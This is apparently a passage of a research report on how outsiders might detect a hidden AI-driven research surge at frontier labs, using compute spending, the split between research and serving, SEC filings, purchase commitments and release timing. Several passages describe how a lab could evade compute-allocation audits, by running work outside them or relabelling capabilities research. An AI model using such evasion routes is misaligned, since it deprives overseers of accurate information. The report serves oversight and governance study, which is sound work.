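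Anthropic's expansion in 2026 shows how hard it is to distinguish preparation for a capability surge from a response to customer demand. In April it signed multi-gigawatt deals with Amazon and Google and added another cloud provider, and in May it rented Colossus 1. Its annualized revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, so it needed far more chips just to serve its customers.

Comparing labs doesn't help much to identify a hidden surge, because several companies are expanding quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and sites belonging to Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all held the record. It is also hard to measure whether one lab's growth is unusual. If the estimates at the start and end of a year can each be wrong by a factor of 1.4, and the errors are independent,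 measured growth of four times could be anything from about 2.5 to 6.4 times. Using the same method at the same sites would narrow that range, since an error that appears in both estimates cancels out.

### Could a surge happen without new hardware?

The main objection to this approach is that, as Stix and colleagues point out, a surge could come almost entirely from better software. Chan, Winter and colleagues distinguish two ways AI could speed up its own development. In a hardware-driven surge, AI helps make more and better chips, which typically takes years because companies have to manufacture the chips and build data centres to house them. In a software-driven surge, AI improves the algorithms, data and code, and a lab can use the improved model almost immediately on chips it already has.

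Counting chips would miss a surge that comes from better algorithms. Suppose a lab quadruples its computing power each year, and better algorithms make each unit of computing three times as effective. Useful computing then grows twelvefold. If AI researchers raise the algorithmic gain from threefold to ninefold, as in the illustration by Stix and colleagues, useful computing grows 36-fold, but an outsider still sees four times as many chips.

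AI agents that do research need computing power to test their ideas. An algorithm that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so a lab with millions of these agents and a fixed number of chips could have far more ideas than it can try. Running the agents would also use some of the chips that their experiments need.

How much this limits a surge depends on whether research labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of a standard economic model and got opposite answers. In the baseline version, more labour can make up for a shortage of computing power (the two are substitutes). In the version that accounts for the growing size of the best models, extra labour achieves little without more computing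 power (the two are complements).

The effect of adding AI researchers could depend heavily on how easily their labour can replace computing power. In a simple model, research output is (½*C*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *C* is computing power, *L* is research labour and *ρ* determines how easily one can replace the other. Suppose that *C* and *L* both start at 1, so output is also 1, and that AI then raises labour to 100 without any new chips. If *ρ* is 0.5, labour and computing power are substitutes and output rises to about 30. If *ρ* is −1, they are complements, and output reaches only 1.98 and can never exceed 2, however many AI researchers the lab adds.

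Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence on this limit mixed. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and they may get better at it, which would let a lab do more with its existing chips. But small experiments may become less informative as the largest models grow. Chan, Winter and colleagues also note that the time training runs take could slow progress, however large the AI workforce is.

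*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines when AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in human labour or computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that, for this to happen, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual increase per point since coding agents launched is 9%. That suggests a surge could not yet sustain itself on fixed hardware, but they stress that both estimates are very uncertain and that the actual figure has been rising.

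A temporary surge is still possible below that threshold. Suppose training has two parts that each use half of the computing power, and AI cuts the computing power needed for one of them to a tenth. The total needed falls to 55%, so the lab can do about 1.8 times as much training with the same chips. Further improvements to that part can't raise the gain above a factor of two, so the surge ends unless AI starts to improve the other part as well. Because the lab needed no new chips, an outsider watching for construction would have seen nothing unusual.

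A longer surge might not require an unusual purchase either. The extra experiments would need more chips, but labs are already adding chips quickly to train ordinary models and serve customers, and they could use those.

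## Can outsiders tell how much computing power goes to research?

A lab can also give its AI researchers more computing power by taking it from customers. The total would not change, so satellite images would show nothing, but the split between research and serving would. In principle, an outsider could detect this by subtraction:

research compute = total compute − serving compute

The 2025 forum post on secret intelligence explosions doubted that outsiders could do this, but labs and analysts have published much more since then.

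Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when AI speeds up a lab's research, the lab has a strong incentive to expand its research compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is research compute. If AI doubles *L*, progress is 1.46 times as fast, and an extra chip also adds 1.46 times as much to progress as before.

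Suppose the lab has 100 units of computing power, uses 55 for research, and moves another 15 from customers to research. Raising *C* from 55 to 70 adds only another 11%, which takes progress to 1.63 times its old rate. In this model, most of the speed-up happens before the lab reallocates any chips, so a lab could be in a surge without changing its allocation. To double research compute along with labour, the lab would need 110 units for research alone, so it would also have to find more chips.

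### Estimating what customers use

One way to estimate serving compute starts from usage. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and do roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each weight they use. Suppose a lab has a billion users, about as many as OpenAI, who each account for 20,000 tokens a day, and that its model uses 200 billion weights for each token:

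10⁹ × 20,000 × 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) = 8 × 10²⁴ operations a day

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If the chips average 10% of that, the lab needs about 460,000 of them. But outsiders are likely to know only one of these inputs, the number of users. The estimate doubles if the model uses twice as many weights or the chips run at half the efficiency. The lab also needs spare chips for busy hours, and may use them for research at night.

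Outsiders can sometimes estimate how many tokens a lab has sold from its revenue and prices. A lab that earns $1 billion from customers who pay $5 per million tokens has sold 200 trillion tokens. This doesn't work for free users or for subscribers, who pay a flat fee however much they use.

A simpler method estimates serving costs from the lab's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. Epoch AI applied it to Anthropic's 2025 figures, as reported by the news site The Information. Revenue was $4.5 billion and the margin was 40%, so serving cost $2.7 billion. The Information also reported $4.1 billion for training models, which Epoch AI treats as research compute. The total, $6.8 billion, matches Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year, but this is weaker evidence than a match between independent sources because all the figures came from one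 outlet. An observer who knew the revenue and cloud bill but guessed a margin of 50% would have put research at $4.55 billion, 11% too high.

### What the labs have spent

Epoch AI has also broken down OpenAI's compute spending for 2024. It used press reports of the company's compute expenses and estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or published between April 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, but only about $500 million of that went to those final runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. A lab could therefore double its experiments without training a noticeably larger model.

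*AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists total cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2025, which fits the roughly even split between research and serving in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026). The most recent split comes from Anthropic's S-1, which Downing summarized in late October in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

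| Lab and period | Total compute spending | Research | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | About $5 billion (74%) | About $1.8 billion, by subtraction |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About $9 billion (55%) | About $7.3 billion, by subtraction |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | More than half | Less than a third |

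The share of OpenAI's computing power that went to research fell by 19 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, but its spending on research rose by 80%. An observer who watched only the share would have concluded that research was getting fewer resources.

A low share of compute spent on serving customers isn't a warning sign either. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a leading lab that has largely automated its research and still spends 20% of its compute on external deployment. OpenAI spent only about 26% on serving in 2024, when AI was doing much less of its research.

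The Anthropic figures are more suggestive. The company spent more on research compute in six months (over half of $8.9 billion, or at least $4.45 billion) than in all of 2025. Customers' share of the bill also seems to have fallen, from 40% to less than a third, although revenue was growing extremely fast. A surge would lower that share. But the 2025 figure comes from press reports and the 2026 figure from a filing, and the two may not count costs the same way.

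Less information is available for the following quarter. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that its compute costs rose to 58% of revenue, but neither figure separates research from serving.

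### How accurate would the estimates need to be?

Suppose an observer puts total compute at 100 ± 15 units and serving at 45 ± 15, where each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the two errors are independent, they combine like this:

research compute = (100 − 45) ± √(15² + 15²) ≈ 55 ± 21

If the lab then moves 15 units from customers to research, the new value of 70 is still inside the old range of 34 to 76. To detect the shift, the observer has to compare two estimates, each with an error of 21 units, so the error on the change is 21 × √2, or about 30 units, twice the size of the shift.

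To bring that error down to 15 units, the observer would need to know both total and serving compute to within 7.5 units. Even then, the observer would detect a real shift of 15 units only half the time. To detect it 19 times in 20, with a false alarm 1 time in 20, the observer would need to know both inputs to within 3.75 units, which is about 4% of total compute and 8% of serving compute.

Real estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's total computing power are less precise than the ± 15 in the example, even before anyone tries to estimate how much goes to serving. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI at the end of 2025 runs from 28% below the central estimate to 25% above it. For Anthropic, the range is 29% below to 44% above. SpaceXAI's is narrower, at 10% below to 14% above, but most of its chips were in two well-documented data centres.

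Using the same method every time makes changes easier to measure, because some errors repeat and cancel out when one estimate is subtracted from another. If the errors in two successive research estimates have a correlation of 0.75, the error on the change is 15 units, compared with 30 if the errors were uncorrelated.

Counting the wrong things can cause a larger error than any of this. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, probably on chips that OpenAI's disclosed total leaves out. Epoch AI's high estimate is that this could take a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI's own fleet. An observer who counted those customers' use as part of serving but left Microsoft's chips out of the total would get 30 units of research instead of 55.

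Some of the compute left after subtraction doesn't go to research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented but plausible breakdown in which 7% of a lab's compute is idle and 4% runs classifiers that check for misuse. If the observer's 55 units included both, only 44 would go to research.

### What customers notice

Customers might notice a shift of computing power to research long before an analyst could measure it. In the interview *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said the company uses three kinds of chip interchangeably to develop models, do its own work and serve customers. A lab with that flexibility can move computing power to research without installing anything. If it moves too much, customers may face tighter limits, slower answers or higher prices, or lose access to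 a model, though all of these also have ordinary causes.

| What customers notice | Ordinary causes | When it would be better evidence of a shift to research |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter usage limits | More customers, heavier use by coding agents, people sharing accounts | Usage is flat and the lab's total compute is growing |
| Slower service | Busy hours, technical faults, a model that is larger or reasons for longer | The same model stays slow for weeks, even at quiet times |
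| Higher prices | Dearer chips, a larger model, a product good enough to charge more for | The price of an existing model rises while the cost of renting chips falls |
| Withdrawn models | Few users, a newer model that needs the chips, legal or security problems | The lab withdraws a popular model and does not replace it |

Rising demand is the most important rival explanation, and Anthropic's experience in the first half of 2026 shows how much it can explain. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. Epoch AI names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes of that year's tight chip supply and a roughly 30% rise in chip rental prices. Anthropic's customers were also running into usage limits. According to a digest of *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Rao said there was an amount of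 computing power for model development "that we will not go below", even if that made customers harder to serve. The digest links this minimum to the usage limits.

Demand alone could have led Anthropic to ration customers' computing power. Suppose it started the year with 100 units, 45 for customers and 55 for research, and customer use grew in line with revenue in the first quarter. Customers would then want 150 units. Anthropic's compute spending reportedly doubled between the first and second quarters, so in this example it would have 200 units. If research kept its 55, customers would get 145, and Anthropic would have to ration them even though research had no more computing power than before.

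Anthropic's research spending was also growing quickly, so the limits probably had both causes. Rao's remark is evidence about priorities, since it means customers bear any shortage. It is poor evidence of a surge, because a lab could have the same policy at any pace of progress. With demand growing this fast, tighter limits were likely whether or not there was a surge, so their likelihood ratio was close to one.

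Outsiders can just as easily make the opposite mistake and miss a real increase in research compute. If a lab adds 50 units of compute and gives them all to research, its research compute nearly doubles, from 55 to 105 units, while the capacity serving customers stays the same. If demand is steady, customers have no new reason to complain.

### Anthropic's own figures

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published some information about how it allocates its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs track their compute allocation, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. It came out days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown.

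In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute, and AI-driven research and development took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents.

Both categories are shares of research compute, so they can't replace the subtraction test. They don't show how much compute Anthropic used for research that week or how much it left for customers. If the company doubled its research compute and divided it the same way, both percentages would stay the same.

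Anthropic's two percentages can show a shift within research that subtraction would miss. If research takes 55 units of computing power, AI-driven work at 12% uses 6.6 of them. If Anthropic tripled that share to 36%, its agents would have almost 20 units, which could be a sign of a surge, but the research total would still be 55 and customers would notice no difference. A regular series of these percentages would therefore be more useful than the two Anthropic gave. A single week's figures are also easy to distort, because a large training run would lower both shares even if safety researchers and AI agents used as much computing power as usual.

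The safety figure also depends on how Anthropic separates safety work from capabilities work, because much research makes a model both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen count any work with some benefit to capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. By that standard, Anthropic's safety share might be well below 6%. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer overcounting capabilities work to undercounting it, and accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect measure. An AI agent can do safety research, so the two categories may also overlap, and the other 82% is not necessarily capabilities research led by people.

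*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", but this is true only for people who can inspect the company's records. Everyone else has to trust the percentages it reports, although Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor measures like these.

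Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants labs to report regularly on how they use their compute and third-party auditors to check the reports. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks, based on a log of every job the lab runs. They argue that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a lab tried to mislead. If that means 6 percentage points, the error on the change between two reports would be about 8.5 points, and auditors would usually detect a shift in research's share of compute from 55% to 70%. Two of their main worries are that a lab could run work on computers outside the audit or label capabilities research as something else.

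## What do financial filings and investor documents reveal?

Financial filings are some of the most trustworthy documents about a lab that sells shares to the public. The lab has less choice over their contents than Anthropic had over which compute percentages to publish in September 2026. US law determines what the accounts must contain, auditors check the yearly figures, and investors can sue if they are false. But filings are meant to help investors value a business, and a lab can meet every requirement without describing its best model.

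### What labs have to disclose

A private US company doesn't have to publish its accounts. When it raises money from private investors, it usually files a short form with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that gives the amount raised and little else. Other details of its finances reach the public through announcements, leaks and, occasionally, other companies' filings.

A listed lab has to report regularly. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering (IPO) that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The table gives the SEC's long-standing deadlines for these reports.

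| Document | What it contains | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 | Accounts, major contracts and risks, before a company first sells shares | At least 15 days before the company starts its tour of investors |
| Annual report | Audited accounts and updated risks | 60 to 90 days after the year ends, depending on the type of company |
| Quarterly report | Unaudited accounts | 40 to 45 days after the quarter ends |
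| Report of a material event | Events on an SEC list, such as an unusual major contract or a chief executive's departure | Usually four business days after the event |
| Insider share sales | Trades by directors, senior officers and owners of more than 10% | Two business days after the trade |
| Bond documents | The borrower's finances and what secures the debt | Before the sale if it is public; otherwise only potential buyers see them |
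| Investor deck | Selected results and forecasts | Usually only if somebody leaks it |

Newly listed companies get longer filing deadlines. Anthropic puts itself in the category with the most time on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so its accounts for the last quarter of 2026 are due by the end of March 2027.

A company can keep its S-1 confidential while the SEC reviews it. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a draft but gave no financial figures, and it did not publish the S-1 until 26 October. OpenAI filed on 8 June, according to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026). If an IPO goes ahead, the company must publish every earlier draft along with the S-1, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, so outsiders can check when a figure or warning first appeared.

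A lab inside a larger company can be almost invisible in that company's accounts. Listed companies report results by segment, and neither Google DeepMind nor Meta's AI lab is a segment. Alphabet, Google's parent, includes the cost of developing its general AI models in its central expenses. Meta includes most of its AI research in the segment that contains Facebook and Instagram. DeepMind's British company publishes its own annual accounts, but they can appear up to nine months after the year ends, and its revenue comes from charging other parts of Alphabet.

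### What did Anthropic earn and spend?

Anthropic's S-1 is the most detailed public account of a frontier lab's finances. The October version covered finances through the end of June, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | About $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
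| Operating profit or loss | $1.7 billion loss | $1.0 billion profit | $0.6 billion loss |

Subtracting the second quarter's figures from the half-year totals gives the first quarter's costs and loss. On these figures, compute costs rose about 64% from the first quarter to the second, less than the doubling described in earlier press reports.

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show an operating loss or an operating profit, depending on which costs are included. Anthropic lost more than $8 billion from operations in 2025, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, which draws on Reuters' report of the confidential draft. It made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, although the second quarter alone was profitable. For the same half-year, Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*,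 gives an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, which excludes share-based pay and some other non-cash costs. He also gives a total loss of about $80 billion. Most of that was a paper loss on notes that investors could convert into shares, which became more valuable as Anthropic's value rose, so it isn't evidence of research spending.

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports two causes for the company's third-quarter return to a loss, which could be mistaken for a sign of a sudden burst of research. Anthropic recorded $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It also bought computing power on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*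 (Rijo, 2026) puts those contracts at $5 billion, about half of the quarter's compute costs.

Because short-term compute carries a premium, a lab's compute costs can rise much faster than its computing power. Anthropic's compute costs rose by 78% between the two quarters. If short-term compute costs 50% more and Anthropic had bought none in the second quarter, the computing power it bought would have risen by only 48%, about as fast as revenue. A lab would pay such a premium either to run experiments sooner or to serve waiting customers.

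### Research and the cost of serving customers

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure line combines cost of revenue (the direct cost of providing what it sells) with research spending, which many companies report separately. Dividing revenue by that line therefore doesn't give a gross margin, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. The only breakdown in the S-1 is the rough split for the first half of 2026 that Downing reported.

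An earlier estimate shows why outsiders needed that split. PitchBook, a financial data company, inferred from information about Anthropic's compute that its second-quarter gross margin was about 44%, which would put direct costs at 56% of revenue. On revenue of $11.6 billion, that is $6.5 billion, more than Anthropic's total compute spending. Direct costs include some things besides compute, but anyone who subtracted them from total compute spending to estimate research compute would have got a negative number.

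The leaked figures that The Information published for 2025 came closer, adding up to $6.8 billion. That is 7% less than the $7.33 billion listed for compute and infrastructure in the draft S-1, though the two totals may not cover exactly the same costs.

### From $518 billion to $895 billion

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something in the future, so it could give earlier warning than costs the company has already paid. The published totals for Anthropic's commitments measured different things, so their apparent 73% growth in five weeks is unreliable.

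| Total | When it became public | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Late September, from the confidential draft | Expected payments to six partners, including some that Anthropic could cancel |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 or 2027, plus $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| $630 billion | 26 October | Seven service agreements and equipment leases, 70% of them non-cancellable by value |
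| About $800 billion | 26 October | A rounded total for compute commitments |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases in force on 30 September or signed later, almost all for compute and infrastructure |

The first total is the sum of the amounts Almazora lists. About 80% of it was for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and leases linked to the chipmaker Broadcom, and Anthropic would owe that money no matter how much capacity it used. Most of the xAI agreement, worth up to $84.5 billion, could be cancelled with 90 days' notice.

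The second total comes from Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Forlini describes $417 billion of it as a deal signed on 31 December 2025, but that amount covers several suppliers and contracts of one to 20 years, so it is more likely a total of the contracts in force on or after that date. Tully counted $630 billion. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and the headline on Downing's article both put the total at roughly $800 billion. Even the November total is incomplete, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside it.

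Individual contracts are a better guide to what changed. The Google commitment rose 9%, from $111.1 billion in the draft to $114.5 billion in October and $121.3 billion in November. The deals with Elon Musk's companies rose 43%, from $84.5 billion for xAI in the draft to $120.5 billion for SpaceX in the October filing. So Anthropic was buying more computing power, but much of the apparent jump from $518 billion to $895 billion probably came from counting more kinds of contract.

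According to Sacra, only $69.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is due in the 12 months after 30 September, and about half is due between 2031 and 2045. Josh You estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year. At that rate, starting from its third-quarter level, the company would spend about $100 billion over those 12 months. The $69.8 billion is below that trend, so it is not evidence of a surge, although Anthropic could still buy more compute at short notice.

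### What suppliers and leaks revealed

A private lab's finances can also become public when another company has to disclose them. Anthropic announced in May that it would rent the Colossus 1 data centre, but outsiders learned the price from the S-1 SpaceX filed for its IPO. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that the filing put Anthropic's contract for SpaceX's Colossus data centres at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

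That is $15 billion a year, about twice what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in 2025. The quarterly amount, $3.75 billion, is more than the company's compute bill for the first three months of 2026. Outsiders knew the price about five months before Anthropic published its own accounts. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* combined the price with funding announcements and leaked investor materials to piece together the company's finances while Anthropic's draft S-1 was still confidential.

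The contract was strong evidence that Anthropic urgently wanted more computing power, but its customers were running into usage limits at the time, which is enough to explain the purchase. Outsiders also can't count on this kind of disclosure. SpaceX reported the contract because it was important to its investors. A deal of the same size would matter much less to Google or Microsoft, which might not have to name the customer.

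OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked. The writer Ed Zitron reported them and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI spent $34 billion that year and took in $13.07 billion, so it lost $20.92 billion on its operations. Its net loss was much larger, at $60.4 billion.

Close to half of OpenAI's costs, or up to about $17 billion, went to Microsoft. This is near Epoch AI's figure of $16.3 billion for OpenAI's total cloud spending that year, but the comparison is rough because OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue and rents computing power from other companies.

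OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was $1.60 for every dollar of revenue, and Anthropic's was about $1.76. Losses this large were therefore normal for a frontier lab and would not have distinguished a lab in a capability surge from the others.

### Risk factors and "closing the loop"

Anthropic added one sentence to its risk warnings that is more direct than anything in its accounts. A company selling shares has to list the risks to investors, and lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of, because investors find it harder to sue over a danger they were told about. Anthropic's list runs to about 90 pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the list includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic has talked about such risks for years, so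 repeating them in an S-1 adds almost no evidence about its current models.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. That is a good reason to expect the company to put computing power into automating research, but a lab could have such a plan for years before its progress sped up.

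The 2 November amendment was more specific. Rijo found new text in which Anthropic said that, based on internal estimates and expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do.

Unlike the general warnings, this sentence is about the rate of progress, refers to internal estimates and was absent from the version published a week earlier. It would be much less likely to appear if Anthropic's research were progressing at its usual pace. Still, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently" reach a threshold, not that it had. It also had a commercial reason to include the sentence, because investors who had just read about closing the loop might take it as good news.

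The change was easy to miss in a document of several hundred pages. An observer is more likely to find such a sentence by comparing each version with the last and reading only the differences than by reading the whole filing once.

### Does a lab have to report a breakthrough?

US law doesn't clearly require a listed company to announce a research advance. The SEC's list of reportable events includes bankruptcies, major acquisitions and changes of auditor, but not a model becoming much better at research. Companies can report such an advance voluntarily, but silence is generally legal unless it makes their other statements misleading.

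In quarterly and annual reports, managers must discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company's results. They might therefore have to mention a capability surge if they expected it to change revenue or costs substantially. But they could describe it as "improved research efficiency", or decide that its effect was still too uncertain to report.

Companies face the most pressure to disclose when they sell shares, because buyers can sue if the S-1 leaves out a material fact it needed to include. This may be why Anthropic added its warning in November. As a listed company, it will still have to update its risk factors, but its next scheduled opportunity is the annual report.

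Filings also leave out details that would help outsiders estimate computing power from spending. Companies attach important contracts, but they can redact terms that are confidential and not material to investors. If the redacted terms include the price per chip or the delivery schedule, an observer who knows a contract is worth $100 billion still can't tell how many chips it buys or when they arrive.

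Share sales are weak evidence about a hidden surge, even though people who know of one might hold on to their shares. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), existing shareholders planned to sell 23.6 million of the 825 million shares on offer, or less than 3%. Staff could also sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. With limits like these, low sales don't show that staff are optimistic. High sales wouldn't show pessimism either, since many employees have most of their wealth in the company and want to buy a house or give to charity.

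Executives often schedule stock sales months in advance to avoid accusations of insider trading. They generally have to wait at least 90 days after adopting a schedule before the first sale, so a scheduled sale reflects a decision made months earlier. It would be more informative if several executives cancelled their schedules in the same quarter, which the company would have to disclose in its next quarterly or annual report.

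### Which figures would a surge move?

Research compute should rise if AI makes each experiment more valuable. Anthropic's estimate for the first half of 2026 is a starting point, but observers will need later figures, calculated in the same way, to detect a change. Even then, a rise could come from more expensive chips or from training a larger model. Compute commitments could rise for the same reasons, or because the company wants to secure scarce chips before its competitors do. They would be better evidence of a surge if they were for capacity within a year and exceeded what customer demand and the existing trend could explain.

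Payroll should grow more slowly than output if AI agents do work that the lab would otherwise hire people to do. Anthropic's accounts fit that pattern. According to Nolan, its adjusted operating margin was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. Those margins imply that costs other than compute, excluding donations and pay in shares, rose by about a fifth, from about $3.8 billion to $4.5 billion. Over the same period, revenue grew by 47% and compute costs by 78%.

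This is weak evidence that AI was replacing research staff. The remaining costs include marketing and office rent as well as salaries, and the adjustment excludes pay in shares, which is a large part of what AI researchers earn. Successful software companies often show the same pattern, because they don't need twice as many employees to serve twice as many customers. Comparing the research payroll with the number of experiments completed would be more useful, but investors don't get either number.

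A sudden new source of revenue would be harder to explain away. A lab that kept its best model to itself could use it to trade on financial markets or design drugs, and the income might appear under a new heading in its filings. Acquisitions and licensing deals can also create new headings, but the company would normally announce those.

Anthropic's accounts contain no such surprise so far. According to Sacra, customers who paid by usage provided 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscribers provided the other 21%. Sacra found no separate, commercially significant income from scientific research. Some internal uses would never produce revenue. Sacra cites a report in The Information that Anthropic's 15-person chip team uses Claude for engineering and design, and any benefit from that would first appear as lower costs or better chips.

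## What does the timing of product releases reveal?

Outsiders can date a product launch to the day and test the model themselves, whereas financial filings describe a quarter that ended weeks earlier. A change in a lab's release schedule is therefore easy to notice, but its cause is much harder to identify. A lab that stops releasing models may be keeping a strong one for internal use, but it may also have a failed training run, a model it considers unsafe, or too few chips to serve one. A lab that releases more often may be doing faster research, or it may be responding to a rival or dividing the same progress into smaller releases.

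### How often do the labs release?

Epoch AI publishes dated scores on its Capabilities Index for models released up to 13 August 2026. Many of these models are small and cheap, so the table below includes only those that beat the same lab's previous best score. Each interval is counted in the year it ended.

| Lab | New bests in 2025 | Average interval | New bests in 2026 | Average interval | Days since last new best, on 13 August |
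|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 72 days | 3 | 44 days | 112 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 80 days | 4 | 49 days | 65 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 86 days | 2 | 134 days | 0 |

Whether OpenAI sped up in 2026 depends on how its releases are counted. Average gaps between new best scores suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic sped up while Google slowed down, but those averages leave out the wait that was still going on in August. With that wait included, OpenAI had three new bests in 245 days, or one every 82 days, which is slower than in 2025. It released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, but that model scored 161.1, just below the 161.7 of April's GPT-5.5 Pro, so it was not a new best. Counting only the main numbered models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, gives one launch every 56 days. Each of these rules is reasonable, so an observer should choose one before looking at the dates.

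Google went 175 days, from February to August 2026, without releasing a model that beat its previous best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It kept releasing models in its smaller Flash series, and one of these, Gemini 3.7 Flash, finally beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2.5 points. If a lab were privately using a large model to train its small ones, one might expect a long gap like this between its top models while the small ones kept improving.

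### Would a lab keep its best model as a teacher?

OpenAI's o1 is a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025, soon after its release, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that the point of such a model is largely "not to deploy it, but to generate training data for the next model" (quoted in Willison, 2025). When o1 reaches a correct answer after many false starts, the lab can delete the false starts and train o3, its successor, on what remains. A lab can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which is called distillation, and sell only the small one, so outsiders might never see the large model.

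A lab can have economic reasons to sell a small model instead of the large one it was distilled from. Suppose the large model costs five times as much to run, and the small one has most of its ability. Few customers will pay five times the price for the extra ability, and the chips needed to serve one customer with the large model could serve five with the small one.

Claude 3.5 Opus is the best-known possible example. Anthropic said it would release this large model but never did. Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Laws* that Anthropic had finished training it and that it performed well. They said Anthropic used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's answers, because selling an improved Sonnet made more economic sense than selling Opus.

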